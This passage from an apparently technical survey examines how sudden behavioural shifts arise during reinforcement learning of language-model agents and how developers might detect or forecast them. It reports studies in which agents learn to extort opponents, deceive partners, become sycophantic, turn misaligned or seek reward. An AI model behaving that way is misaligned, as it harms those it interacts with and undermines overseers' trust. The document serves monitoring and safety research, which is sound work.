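Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) report the clearest sequence of stages in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. They trained pairs of 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection, each earning 1 per round. In another experiment, one agent was a "shaper" that updated its weights only after its opponent had updated five times. This let it learn how its own play affected what the opponent learned, as the extorting agents of Meulemans and colleagues did.

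The shaper ended with 3.96 per round while its opponent got 0.10, less than it would have earned from mutual defection. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while, which kept the opponent cooperating. In the last and most harmful stage, it slowly reduced its cooperation until exploitation was almost complete. The published curves average five seeds, so the sharp drop must have come at a similar point in most runs, but its exact speed in any one run is uncertain.

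Training can also reduce deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) found that models sometimes deceived their partners under a neutral prompt, and that telling them to be truthful didn't reliably help. Training them with rewards that penalised leaving the partner with false beliefs worked better. This result doesn't show how quickly the deception fell.

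### From small models to frontier training

Tran and Yu, Piche and colleagues, and Garcia Segura and colleagues trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, and all three groups adjusted only a small set of added weights. Tran and Yu's longest runs covered about 100,000 periods of play. Longer training might uncover strategies that these models never tried, or remove behaviour that looked settled when the runs stopped.

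The scripted rivals also limit the conclusions. The cheater responds to a price war only if the price falls below an exact threshold, so a price one cent too high earns nothing extra. This makes the useful strategy hard to find and may exaggerate the plateau before the model learns it. A rival that became more cautious with each punishment would reward partial steps and might produce a more gradual change. In self-play, where both sides were still learning, no model learned to punish.

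The basic rates are uncertain because there were so few seeds. Four of the nine pairs enforced high prices, which is compatible with a true rate between 14 and 79 per cent. Among other models that Tran and Yu trained with GRPO against the same cheater, three of nine pairs enforced high prices.

Whether larger models would change sooner depends on what they do before training. Tran and Yu found that untrained models with up to 32 billion parameters started price wars no more often than the small ones, so size alone may not make a rare strategy appear sooner. But the untrained 32-billion-parameter model matched about 16 per cent of the cheater's cuts, compared with 0.1 per cent for the smallest, and GPT-5.2 matched price cuts in full with no market training. Reinforcement learning could strengthen this matching from the first updates, without the long plateau that came before the price wars.

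## How can a shift be detected while training runs?

An apparent jump may come from a real change in the agents, or from how a researcher scored, averaged or sampled their behaviour. A developer who wants an alarm for sudden changes needs to tell these apart. Researchers have argued most about scoring, mainly in work on language models.

### Jumps created by the score

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) drew attention to tasks on which small models do no better than chance but models above a certain size do much better. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scores. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose it gets each token right with probability $p$, and an answer counts only if all $L$ tokens are right. If the errors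 are independent, the average score is $p^L$, which can stay near zero for a long time while $p$ rises smoothly.

The same arithmetic applies to social behaviour. Suppose a researcher calls a game cooperative only if two agents both cooperate in all ten rounds, which takes 20 cooperative moves in a row:

| Moves that are cooperative | Games that count as cooperative |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% |
| 75% | 0.3% |
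| 80% | 1% |
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 100% | 100% |

The agents improve by the same amount at every step, but two-thirds of the way through, the score is still only 12 per cent.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on the arithmetic of GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong tokens instead of exact answers, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. Adding test questions gave the test enough resolution to show that even the smallest models beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claimed jumps.

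One reply is that the 2022 paper had already found three tasks on which performance jumped even under scores that give partial credit. However, Schaeffer and colleagues class a version of one of those scores as non-linear too, which weakens this reply. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists tasks such as modular arithmetic where jumps remain under other metrics. It also questions the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen for jumps, which divides the range of results by the typical step between neighbouring models. Four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent get 8.5, far below the threshold of 100, although the last step looks like a jump.

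In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) evaluated models at checkpoints during training. On four hard tests, the models scored no better than chance until their training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell to about 2.2. On the two multiple-choice tests that they checked further, the same threshold appeared when they measured the probability of the right answer instead of counting correct answers. Performance climbed gradually after that point, so the results are evidence for a plateau with a definite end rather than for a jump.

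*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. Most of the evidence compares models of different sizes, so it bears only indirectly on changes during one training run. A threshold can also be real even when an alternative score changes smoothly. In the commons game, for example, a patch can regrow only if at least one apple is left, however smoothly the agents' harvesting improves.

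### Averages and gaps between checkpoints

Averaging across runs has the opposite effect and can hide real jumps. Suppose ten runs each drop from 90 to 10 per cent cooperation in a single step, the first at step 1,100, the next at step 1,200 and so on. The average falls by 8 points every 100 steps, which looks like a gradual decline. After five drops it is 50 per cent, although every run is at either 90 or 10 per cent.

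Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this pattern across model sizes. They trained small networks to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than those in their training data. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As size increased, more runs succeeded, so the average rose fairly smoothly, but the most common result jumped.

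The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so the all-or-nothing score had not created them. They also found clusters in a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, which they retrained 80 times after randomising its last layers. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the data formed a single cluster ($p < 0.001$). For multi-agent training, this suggests plotting the spread of runs at each checkpoint as well as the average.

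Sparse checkpoints can make a gradual change look abrupt. If a developer tests agents only at steps 1,000 and 2,000, a decline spread over 900 steps appears as a single drop. A logarithmic scale on the time axis can have a similar effect. Zhao notes in a monograph on deep learning that plots of grokking often use this scale, which makes a change from step 10,000 to step 20,000 look no wider than a change from step 10 to step 20.

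A statistical test can show that a difference between two checkpoints is too large to be noise, but not how steep the change was between them. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, varied the difficulty of planning tasks for language-model agents. They counted a "cliff" only if the evidence showed that success fell by more than 30 percentage points between neighbouring settings, after correcting for the number of comparisons. They also ran finer scans to see how steep the change was. If a developer applied their test to two checkpoints with 100 games each, a fall from 90 to 40 per cent would pass at the 1 per cent level before any correction for multiple comparisons, but a fall from 90 to 50 would not.

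Good evidence for a real jump during training would include:

- curves for individual runs, because an average can smooth out jumps at different times;
- continuous measures, such as the probability of cooperating, alongside any pass-or-fail score;
- checkpoints close enough together for several to fall within the change;
- repeated seeds, to find out whether the jump recurs and how much its timing varies.

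Evidence of a shift is more convincing when several continuous measures change at the same moment than when only one does. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) applies this reasoning to a change in a model's output that appeared in word length, vocabulary and other statistics at once.

### What to record about behaviour

Developers always have reward data, but a complete change of strategy may not show up in it. *Beyond Rewards* (2022) cites hide-and-seek, where behaviour changed substantially while the reward curve stayed smooth. Reward can also stay level when agents stop punishing price cuts, as it did in one of Tran and Yu's models.

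It is better to record at least each agent's own reward and the four measures from the commons game: efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. In a repeated dilemma, it also helps to record how often agents cooperate after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. Two agents that always cooperate, two that play grim trigger and two that play Pavlov all cooperate in every round until one defects. Their overall cooperation rates are identical, and only their behaviour after a defection distinguishes them.

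Some outcomes may be too rare to give a reliable rate, so the log should include how often each one occurred. A developer needs a forced-deviation test for outcomes that never occur. In competitive games, matches against earlier checkpoints can reveal forgetting that doesn't show up in the current reward.

All these measures require someone to decide beforehand what matters. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, propose a more general method. They compare the distribution of a model's outputs just before a given point with the distribution just after it, and look for points where the two differ most. One of their measures is the total variation distance,

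$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$$

where $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities of output $x$ before and after. If an agent goes from cooperating 90 per cent of the time to 60 per cent, the distance is 0.3.

With several agents, the outputs to compare are their joint actions. Suppose two agents choose A together half the time and B together the other half. Later, each still chooses A half the time, but independently of the other. Neither agent's own distribution has changed, so the distance for each is 0. But the probabilities of the joint outcomes AA, AB, BA and BB have gone from 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5 to 0.25 each, a distance of 0.5. Monitoring the agents one at a time would miss this complete loss of coordination.

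Arnold and colleagues tested the method on single language models. They found that some changes in output during training were rapid and affected many prompts at once, but others came at different times for different prompts, so a small set of test situations could miss some. The method also detects trivial changes. When the researchers gave a family of models whole numbers as prompts, the outputs changed sharply between the prompts 2020 and 2021, probably because those models encode numbers up to 2020 as one token and larger ones as two. During a live run, the method can detect a change only after a delay, because it needs some checkpoints from after the change.

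*Beyond Rewards* presents a multi-agent algorithm that clusters recordings of play at two levels, the joint behaviour of the group and the behaviour of each agent. The clusters help a researcher see when new patterns appear during training. Because the algorithm works on existing recordings, it is better suited to explaining a change afterwards than to detecting it as it happens.

### A running alarm

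Once a developer has a measure, change-point detection can decide when it has moved. A standard method from industrial quality control is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. To watch for a fall, it keeps a running total

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + (\mu - k) - x_t\big)$$

which starts at zero. Here $x_t$ is the latest reading, $\mu$ is the normal average, and $k$ is an allowance for small dips. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds a set level $h$.

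Take a cooperation rate that normally averages 0.90, with an allowance of 0.03 and an alarm level of 0.12. Only readings below 0.87 add to the total:

| Reading | Cooperation rate | 0.87 minus the rate | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.17 (alarm) |

The total was last zero at reading 2, which suggests that the change began soon after. A developer who keeps recent checkpoints can go back to that point.

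A plain threshold at 0.78 would also have caught this fall at the fourth reading. CUSUM is more useful for small shifts that last. If the rate drops to 0.84 and stays there, each reading adds 0.03 to the sum and the alarm goes off at the fifth, while the rate never crosses the plain threshold. A gradual decline can also trigger CUSUM, so the developer still has to examine closely spaced checkpoints to tell whether the change was abrupt.

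To watch for a rise, such as a price creeping up, a second total adds $x_t - \mu - k$ instead.

False alarms come partly from noise in the readings. With a true rate of 0.90, a reading based on 20 independent moves has a standard error of 0.067, more than twice the allowance. With 1,000 moves it is about 0.009. Moves within a game usually depend on each other, so real readings are noisier than this.

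False alarms increase with the number of measures. If each detector gives one false alarm per 1,000 readings on average, a developer who watches 40 measures at 500 checkpoints (20,000 readings) can expect about 20 false alarms even if nothing changes. Raising the alarm threshold reduces that number but delays the detection of real shifts. The developer can also confirm each alarm with repeated tests before acting on it, as Hao and colleagues did.

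Training is supposed to change the agents, so CUSUM with a fixed average will report ordinary learning as a shift. If the average follows recent readings instead, CUSUM can miss a slow decline. Suppose the cooperation rate falls by 0.01 at every reading and the detector compares it with the mean of the previous five. Each reading is exactly 0.03 below that mean, which the allowance cancels, so the alarm never triggers, even if cooperation falls to zero. With the average fixed at 0.90, the same decline triggers the alarm at the eighth reading, when the rate is 0.82.

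Fixed averages therefore suit behaviour that should not change, such as cooperation that agents have already learned or a low rate of deception. For behaviour that is still developing, a developer could compare the run with others at the same stage, but this requires several runs and works badly if the behaviour jumps at different times in different runs.

### Signals inside the network

A network's parameters may reorganise in ways that behavioural measures miss. Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics that describes models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. Regret here is the best possible average return minus the agent's average return.

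Their main measure is the local learning coefficient, written $\lambda$. It describes the region of parameter settings near a checkpoint whose regret exceeds the checkpoint's by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^\lambda$. With a single parameter $w$ and regret $w^2$, the region has a width proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If regret is $w^4$, it is flatter near its minimum and $\lambda = 1/4$. A parameter that has no effect on regret adds nothing to $\lambda$. A low coefficient therefore means that many nearby settings work almost equally well, and in this sense the policy is simple.

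The theory describes an idealised learner that spreads its belief over all parameter settings. After $n$ episodes, this learner favours the region with the lowest value of

$$nG + \lambda \ln n$$

where $G$ is the regret. Early on, a simple policy can win despite its higher regret. The regret term grows faster, so a more complex and more successful policy eventually takes over. Suppose the complex policy has a coefficient 100 higher and regret 0.1 lower. The two are level at about 9,100 episodes. With 5 per cent fewer episodes, the learner favours the simple policy by a factor of roughly $e^{40}$, and with 5 per cent more it favours the complex one by about the same factor. Evidence that accumulates steadily can thus produce a sudden change of policy.

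Elliott and colleagues checked whether ordinary training behaves similarly. A simulated mouse had to reach a piece of cheese on an open grid of 11 by 11 cells. In 40 per cent of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The agent typically went through three phases, and the researchers estimated the coefficient in each one over 25 runs:

| Phase | What the mouse does | Average coefficient |
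|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

Regret stayed roughly level within each phase and fell quickly between phases, while the coefficient rose. The researchers also identified the phases by measuring how far the agent's action probabilities were from those of each typical policy, a method that does not use regret.

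These results support the theory, with some limits. Elliott and colleagues chose the settings that most often produced all three phases, and under other settings some runs skipped the second phase. The coefficient also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 47 in the second phase and 85 in the third, so a rise within one run is more informative than any particular value. It is still unclear how the idealised learner relates to ordinary training by small steps.

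The experiment had only one agent, so its jumps had no social cause. A sudden change in a multi-agent run may not have one either. To test this, researchers can resume training from a checkpoint saved before the jump, with the other agents frozen. If the jump still happens, it didn't depend on the others' learning.

The theory doesn't carry over easily to several learners. The best possible return changes as the others learn, so the return that counts as zero regret changes too. The main theorem also assumes that no episode can return more than the best policy's average from the same start. This assumption fails when a partner acts at random. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, if the partner cooperates half the time, the best policy averages 2.9 in a single round, but the round returns 3.8 when the partner happens to cooperate.

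### Which situations and layers are involved

The same group's follow-up, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (2026), uses susceptibilities to study individual parts of the network. A susceptibility estimates how much the complexity of one part, such as a layer, would change if a particular starting position became slightly more common in training. A large value suggests that the part matters for handling that position.

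In the first phase, the mouse's moves don't depend on where the cheese is, but the susceptibilities already distinguished positions where its policy could reach the cheese from most other positions. A few unusual positions near the top-left corner also stood out. When the researchers removed these from training, only 67 per cent of runs reached the third phase, compared with 91 per cent normally and 89 per cent when they removed a matching set from the opposite corner. This is good evidence that the susceptibilities had detected something that affects later learning.

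However, a network can change internally with little change in behaviour. During the third phase the policy hardly changed, but the susceptibilities shrank several-fold and the learning coefficient fell, so an alarm on either measure would have gone off anyway. The researchers also tested how easily they could steer the agent by altering its internal activity. This test didn't show the same decline, so the methods capture different aspects of the network.

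The amount of computation is another obstacle. Both methods sample many slightly altered copies of the network, and each copy has to play before researchers can estimate its regret. Researchers have applied susceptibilities to language models with more than a billion parameters, but that version needs only the model's predictions on text.

Internal signals that take less compute to track may be unreliable. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on narrow bad advice starts to give harmful answers on other subjects. Earlier work had linked this to a sudden turn in the direction the model's added weights were moving. Rao and colleagues trained one model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They saw the turn in the first stage but not in the later ones, and it didn't consistently match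 changes in behaviour. The model's behaviour was also misleading, because it seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared once the researchers made the safe and risky answers similar in length.

Little research examines the internals of agents that learn together. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation* examined a shared network's representations, and Yamaguchi tracked prediction errors, but both used these signals mainly to compare settings rather than successive checkpoints. *Beyond Rewards* covers multi-agent training over time but analyses behaviour rather than network internals.

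### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it can reveal | Cost | Tried on several learning agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards and social measures | Who gains, who loses, and effects on shared resources | Low | Yes |
| Forced deviations and matches with old checkpoints | Responses and weaknesses that ordinary play hides | Moderate: extra games at each checkpoint | Yes, though forced deviations mostly after training |
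| Distance between output distributions | Changes that nobody thought to measure | Moderate to high: many sampled outputs | No, single language models |
| Clustering of recorded play | New patterns in a group or an agent | Moderate: a separate model to train | Yes, after the event |
| CUSUM | Small, lasting shifts in a chosen measure | Very low | No known trial |
| Local learning coefficient | Changes in the complexity of a policy | High: many altered copies, each of which must play | No, one agent in a grid |
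| Susceptibilities | The situations and layers involved in a change | Very high: the same for many situations | No, one agent in a grid |

A developer can use the less demanding methods to decide when to run the more demanding ones. They could record social measures at every checkpoint, run CUSUM on the few that should stay stable, and keep a rolling store of closely spaced checkpoints. If CUSUM raised an alarm, they would run forced-deviation tests on the stored checkpoints from before and after the change, rather than stop the run immediately. Several reruns from just before the change, each with a new seed, would show how much chance affected whether and when it occurred.

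## Can a shift be predicted before it happens?

CUSUM and similar detectors react only after behaviour has started to change. A forecast needs a quantity that changes earlier. In the worked example of two players with one table, that quantity is the estimate for defecting. It starts at 6, and its distance from 5 shrinks by 4 per cent every round. It falls below 5.5, the estimate for cooperating, once $0.96^n$ is less than one half, at $n = 17$. The first switch could not have been predicted from the players' moves, but anyone who could read the table after the first round could have predicted the round in which it would happen.

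Large networks rarely show clear signs of a coming shift, so researchers look for indirect ones. Ecologists and physicists watch how fast a system recovers from small disturbances. More recently, researchers working on language models have used ideas from population genetics to study how fast a rare behaviour spreads under a given reward.

### Critical slowing down

Let $x_t$ be the distance between some measure, such as the cooperation rate, and its usual level at reading $t$. A simple model of a system near a resting point is

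$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + \text{noise}$$

where $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and the noise has variance $s^2$. Each reading keeps a share $a$ of the previous deviation. If a changing setting gradually destabilises the resting point, $a$ rises towards 1 and disturbances take longer and longer to fade, which is known as critical slowing down.

Slow recovery also lets disturbances pile up. In the long run the variance $V$ is the same from one reading to the next, so $V = a^2V + s^2$, which gives

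$$V = \frac{s^2}{1-a^2}$$

| $a$ | Readings for a disturbance to halve | Variance, in units of $s^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50.3 |

The usual level of $x$ can stay the same while this happens. As $a$ went from 0.5 to 0.95, the variance of the fluctuations around that level would grow almost eightfold, but a developer who plotted only the average cooperation rate would see a flat line.

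In theory, smooth Q-learners recover more slowly from small disturbances as a shift approaches. In the driving game, where two agents want to choose the same action, the even split loses stability when the exploration level $T$ falls to $1/2$. Under the smooth equation, a small deviation from the even split that is shared by both agents shrinks at a rate proportional to $T - 1/2$. Recovery therefore takes five times as long at $T = 0.6$ as at $T = 1$, and fifty times as long at $T = 0.51$.

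### Pauses at a boundary between outcomes

Learning can also slow down when no setting is changing. *Multi-stability*, a worked code example published by Barfuss, demonstrates this with the model from *Collective cooperative intelligence*, in which two learners share an environment that defection can ruin. The discount factor is 0.75, inside the range where full cooperation and full defection are both stable. One agent starts with a 95 per cent probability of cooperating when the environment is healthy, and the code runs with 300 different starting probabilities for the other.

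Of the 300 runs, 138 ended in full defection and 162 in full cooperation. The boundary separating these outcomes lies between starting probabilities of 0.1647584 and 0.1647587. Learners that start next to this boundary take about ten times as long to converge as when they start near full cooperation, and about four times as long as when the second agent starts near full defection.

The delay comes from a saddle, a resting point that attracts learners from some directions and repels them in others. In this case, the saddle is where both agents cooperate a little over 60 per cent of the time. Learners that start near the boundary move towards the saddle, linger there and then leave for one of the two stable outcomes. This is why the two paths that Barfuss and colleagues compared seemed to have converged for more than 200 steps before they separated.

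The pause lasts longer the closer the learners start to the boundary. A run that starts at 0.2 takes 253 steps and one that starts at 0.175 takes 298. Judging by those two figures, each tenfold reduction in the distance adds roughly 80 steps, which would put the slowest runs at about 700. A very long pause therefore requires the learners to start extremely close to the boundary, and in real training, sampling noise would usually push them off it sooner.

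The two kinds of slowing call for different responses from a developer. When a setting approaches its critical value, the agents are at a resting point that is still stable, and the remedy is to stop changing the setting. At a saddle, the agents will move away even if the settings are held constant. The average behaviour looks equally flat in both cases, but a developer can tell them apart by copying the run, nudging the copies slightly in several directions and continuing training. At a weakened but stable resting point, the nudges slowly shrink. At a saddle, some of them grow, and copies nudged in opposite directions can end up with opposite behaviour.

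### How the warning fails

Ecologists have looked for critical slowing down as a warning sign in lakes, fisheries and other systems that can collapse. The ways it fails in those systems also apply to training.

A chance disturbance can push a system out of a basin that is still stable, without any slowing beforehand. The Stag Hunt learners of Geng and colleagues switched from defection to cooperation this way, through lucky or unlucky samples, while exploration stayed at 0.1. There is also no slowing before a learner switches because a different action has become its top-rated one. In the shared table, the gap between the estimate for defecting and 5 shrank by 4 per cent every round until the switch.

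A shift can also be missed if exploration falls quickly, because the agents may pass the critical value before anyone has enough readings to notice. The slowing itself makes the readings less informative, since each one mostly repeats the last. At $a = 0.95$, 100 readings measure the variance only about as well as five independent ones would, with a standard error of around 60 per cent. Reducing that error to 20 per cent takes about 1,000 readings.

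False alarms have several sources. If agents gradually go from cooperating 95 per cent of the time to 50 per cent, the sampling variance of the measured rate rises fivefold simply because it is highest for rates near 50 per cent. Genuine slowing can also occur without leading to a jump. In the driving game it precedes a split that begins gradually, so an alarm that correctly detected the loss of stability would still be wrong to predict an abrupt change.

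A falling learning rate can be mistaken for a loss of stability. Near a resting point, $a$ is roughly $1 - \eta k$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $k$ is the strength of the pull back to the resting point. Many schedules lower $\eta$ during training, which raises $a$ even though the resting point is no less stable. The noise from each update also shrinks with $\eta$, so the variance is roughly proportional to $\eta/k$. Lowering the learning rate therefore slows recovery but reduces the variance. A weakening pull also slows recovery, but it increases the variance, so an alarm that requires both slower recovery and higher variance would not be triggered by the schedule.

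*Multi-stability* does not test such an alarm. Its equations average out the noise, so there is no variance to measure, and each agent's policy is a couple of probabilities rather than a deep network. A proper test would fix the alarm rule in advance, apply it to many deep multi-agent training runs, and count both missed jumps and false alarms.

### How rare behaviours grow

Critical slowing down is a sign that the agents' current behaviour may change, but it doesn't show what will replace it. If a developer has a particular behaviour in mind, such as starting price wars or misleading a partner, a more direct approach is to measure how common it is and how much reward it brings, then calculate how fast training will spread it.

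Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for a language model with 501 billion parameters. The company trained it partly with GRPO, which scores each answer against others to the same prompt. Suppose a share $p$ of the answers show a behaviour, and these score $g$ standard deviations higher than the rest. The group's average is then $gp$ standard deviations above the average for answers without the behaviour, so answers with it get an average credit of $g(1-p)$ and the others get $-gp$.

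Training strengthens each kind of answer in proportion to its credit and to how often it appears. That makes $p \times g(1-p)$ for answers with the behaviour and $-(1-p) \times gp$ for the rest, a difference of $2gp(1-p)$. The difference drives the behaviour's log-odds, $L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,p(1-p)$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training set-up. A small change in $L$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so the behaviour's frequency follows

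$$\frac{dp}{dt} = c\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad c = 2\kappa\eta g$$

This has the same form as the simple model of Tran and Yu's price wars. Integrating it gives the time needed to go from one frequency to another, as the difference between the values of

$$\frac{1}{c}\left[\,2\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p}\right]$$

at the end and at the start. Ordinary logistic growth, $dp/dt = c\,p(1-p)$, makes a useful comparison. It describes a gene variant with a fixed advantage, which spreads whether or not anyone happens to sample it. With $c = 1$ in both cases, the times are:

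| Rise in frequency | Growth under GRPO | Share of total | Logistic growth | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 905 | 88% | 2.3 | 25% |
| 1% to 10% | 95 | 9% | 2.4 | 26% |
| 10% to 90% | 27 | 3% | 4.4 | 48% |

The time units in the two laws aren't comparable, but the shares of total time spent at each stage are. Under logistic growth, the visible part of the change, from 10 to 90 per cent of answers, takes almost half the time. Under GRPO, 97 per cent of the time has passed before the behaviour reaches 10 per cent of answers. The GRPO curve therefore looks like a long plateau followed by a jump, even though the reward for the behaviour and all the settings stay constant.

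While the behaviour is rare, the wait before it takes off is close to $1/(cp_0)$, where $p_0$ is its starting frequency. A behaviour that starts at 0.2 per cent reaches 10 per cent in half the time of one that starts at 0.1 per cent, so an accurate forecast depends on measuring a very rare behaviour accurately. Reflection AI measured $p_0$ and $g$ from a few dozen groups of answers before reinforcement learning began. If that meant 40 groups of eight, a behaviour with a true frequency of 0.1 per cent would not appear in the sample about 73 per cent of the time, and would then be missing from the forecast.

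### How well the forecasts fitted

Reflection AI fitted the constant $\kappa\eta$ on one completed run and reused it for the others. The best evidence is for reward, which the same reasoning predicts will rise at the rate $\kappa\eta\sigma_R$, where $\sigma_R$ is the spread of rewards within a group. Over 318 training runs, the predicted gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual ones. A simpler predictor, the score the model could reach if it always gave the best of several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46.

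The report says that the equation correctly predicted whether a given reward function would make misbehaviour more or less common, but it gives no correlation comparable to the one for reward. The developers relied on these forecasts to design filters and reward changes meant to remove habits such as needless formatting. Predicting the direction is useful, but it is a much weaker test than predicting when a take-off will happen, because the direction depends only on the sign of $g$.

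Even with a single learner, $g$ may also not stay fixed, because GRPO measures it in standard deviations of reward. If the behaviour causes most of the variation in reward, the standard deviation is small while the behaviour is rare, so $g$ starts large. In the extreme case where nothing else affects the reward, the growth rate is instead proportional to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$. The rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent then takes 63 per cent of the total time rather than 88, so there is still a plateau but the take-off is less abrupt.

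The starting score can also be a poor predictor. Reflection AI rewrote the reasoning in its example answers more concisely. This didn't change the model's conversational rating before reinforcement learning, but the rating rose much faster during the same training.

The equation also describes an average over many samples, and real training uses a limited number. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied a model that had to choose between retrying a key that had failed and switching to a hammer. When the model rarely switched at the start, reinforcement learning cut the small probability it gave the hammer by a quarter to a half. Training couldn't reward an action the model didn't take, but it kept rewarding the key, which usually worked. The same starting model could learn to switch with one group size and not with another, so chance in the early samples can decide whether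 a useful behaviour spreads or dies out.

Developers sometimes get round this by introducing the behaviour themselves. Reflection AI's model rarely declined questions it couldn't answer, so the company first trained it on examples in which two-thirds of the answers were such refusals. Tran and Yu similarly forced price wars into a tenth of their model's answers. In the growth law, both interventions moved $p_0$ past most of the plateau.

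### Behaviours that ride along with success

A behaviour can spread without being what the reward is for, as long as it tends to occur in answers that score well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track the average of a trait from one generation to the next. For a trait that can be scored from the answer alone, it says

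$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here $T$ is the average level of the trait, $s$ is its score in a particular answer, and $\omega$ is the factor by which one update multiplies that answer's probability. Suppose 20 per cent of answers contain flattery, and an update multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of the others by 0.95. The new share is $0.2 \times 1.2 = 24$ per cent, and the covariance is 0.04, exactly the increase. (Traits inside the network need a second term, because the same answer may score differently after the update.)

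Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice sums. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was right. A model that often gets the sum wrong gains by following a suggestion that is right half the time, since guessing among four options succeeds only a quarter of the time. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the resulting models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Estimates from the Price equation closely tracked this growth in sycophancy over 100 updates.

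That agreement is less of a forecast than it looks. The equation is an identity that holds for any update, so the experiment tested whether a limited sample of answers gives a good estimate. And $\omega$ compares the probability of an answer before and after the update, so nobody can calculate it until the update has happened. To predict a shift, a developer has to guess $\omega$ in advance. The growth law is one such guess. For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference in $\omega$ between answers with the trait and answers without it. By Reflection AI's reasoning, this difference is itself about $c\,p(1-p)$.

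The equation is still useful for finding out *why* a trait is spreading. For example, when some of Tran and Yu's models learned to copy the cheater's prices, punishment of price cuts spread too, even though training never rewarded the models for punishing.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, addresses the same question on a larger scale. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. They aim to identify which pressure favours a misaligned trait so that developers can change that pressure instead of penalising the trait after it appears.

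Researchers in this area also look for thresholds across settings. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training favours reasoning about how to obtain reward (reward-seeking) over behaviour that earns reward without it. In the model, the more varied the training tasks are, the rarer reward-seeking can be at the start and still take over. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. The model predicts where training ends up, but not when in a run reward-seeking would take over.

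### Nearly straight paths

However, there is evidence that reinforcement learning changes language models in a very regular way. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares models' weights before and after training. The difference is a large matrix that can be broken down into simple patterns of decreasing size. The largest pattern alone recovered over 99 per cent of the improvement in reasoning. It also grew almost linearly throughout training, so the researchers could extrapolate the final weights from a short early stretch. This cut training time by a factor of up to 2.5 and kept more than 96 per cent of the reasoning performance. The result held for 13 models and ten algorithms.

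Behaviour can jump even when the weights move in a straight line. Suppose the log-odds of an action rise by 0.1 with every update, starting from a probability of 0.1 per cent. The probability reaches 1 per cent after 23 updates and 10 per cent after 47, then passes 50 per cent at update 70. An agent that always takes its most likely action switches completely at that update. A developer could easily foresee this kind of jump by extrapolating the weights from an early window, loading them into a copy of the model, and running behavioural tests on it before training reaches that point.

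It is unclear whether this would work for social behaviour. Cai and colleagues measured reasoning, and a pattern that accounts for 99 per cent of the gain in reasoning may leave out a behaviour that appears in one answer in a thousand. The growth law and the straight path can both be right for the same run, because a rare behaviour contributes very little to the overall change in the weights until it starts to grow rapidly. The extrapolated model would then reason about as well as the real one but lack the behaviour the developer was worried about.

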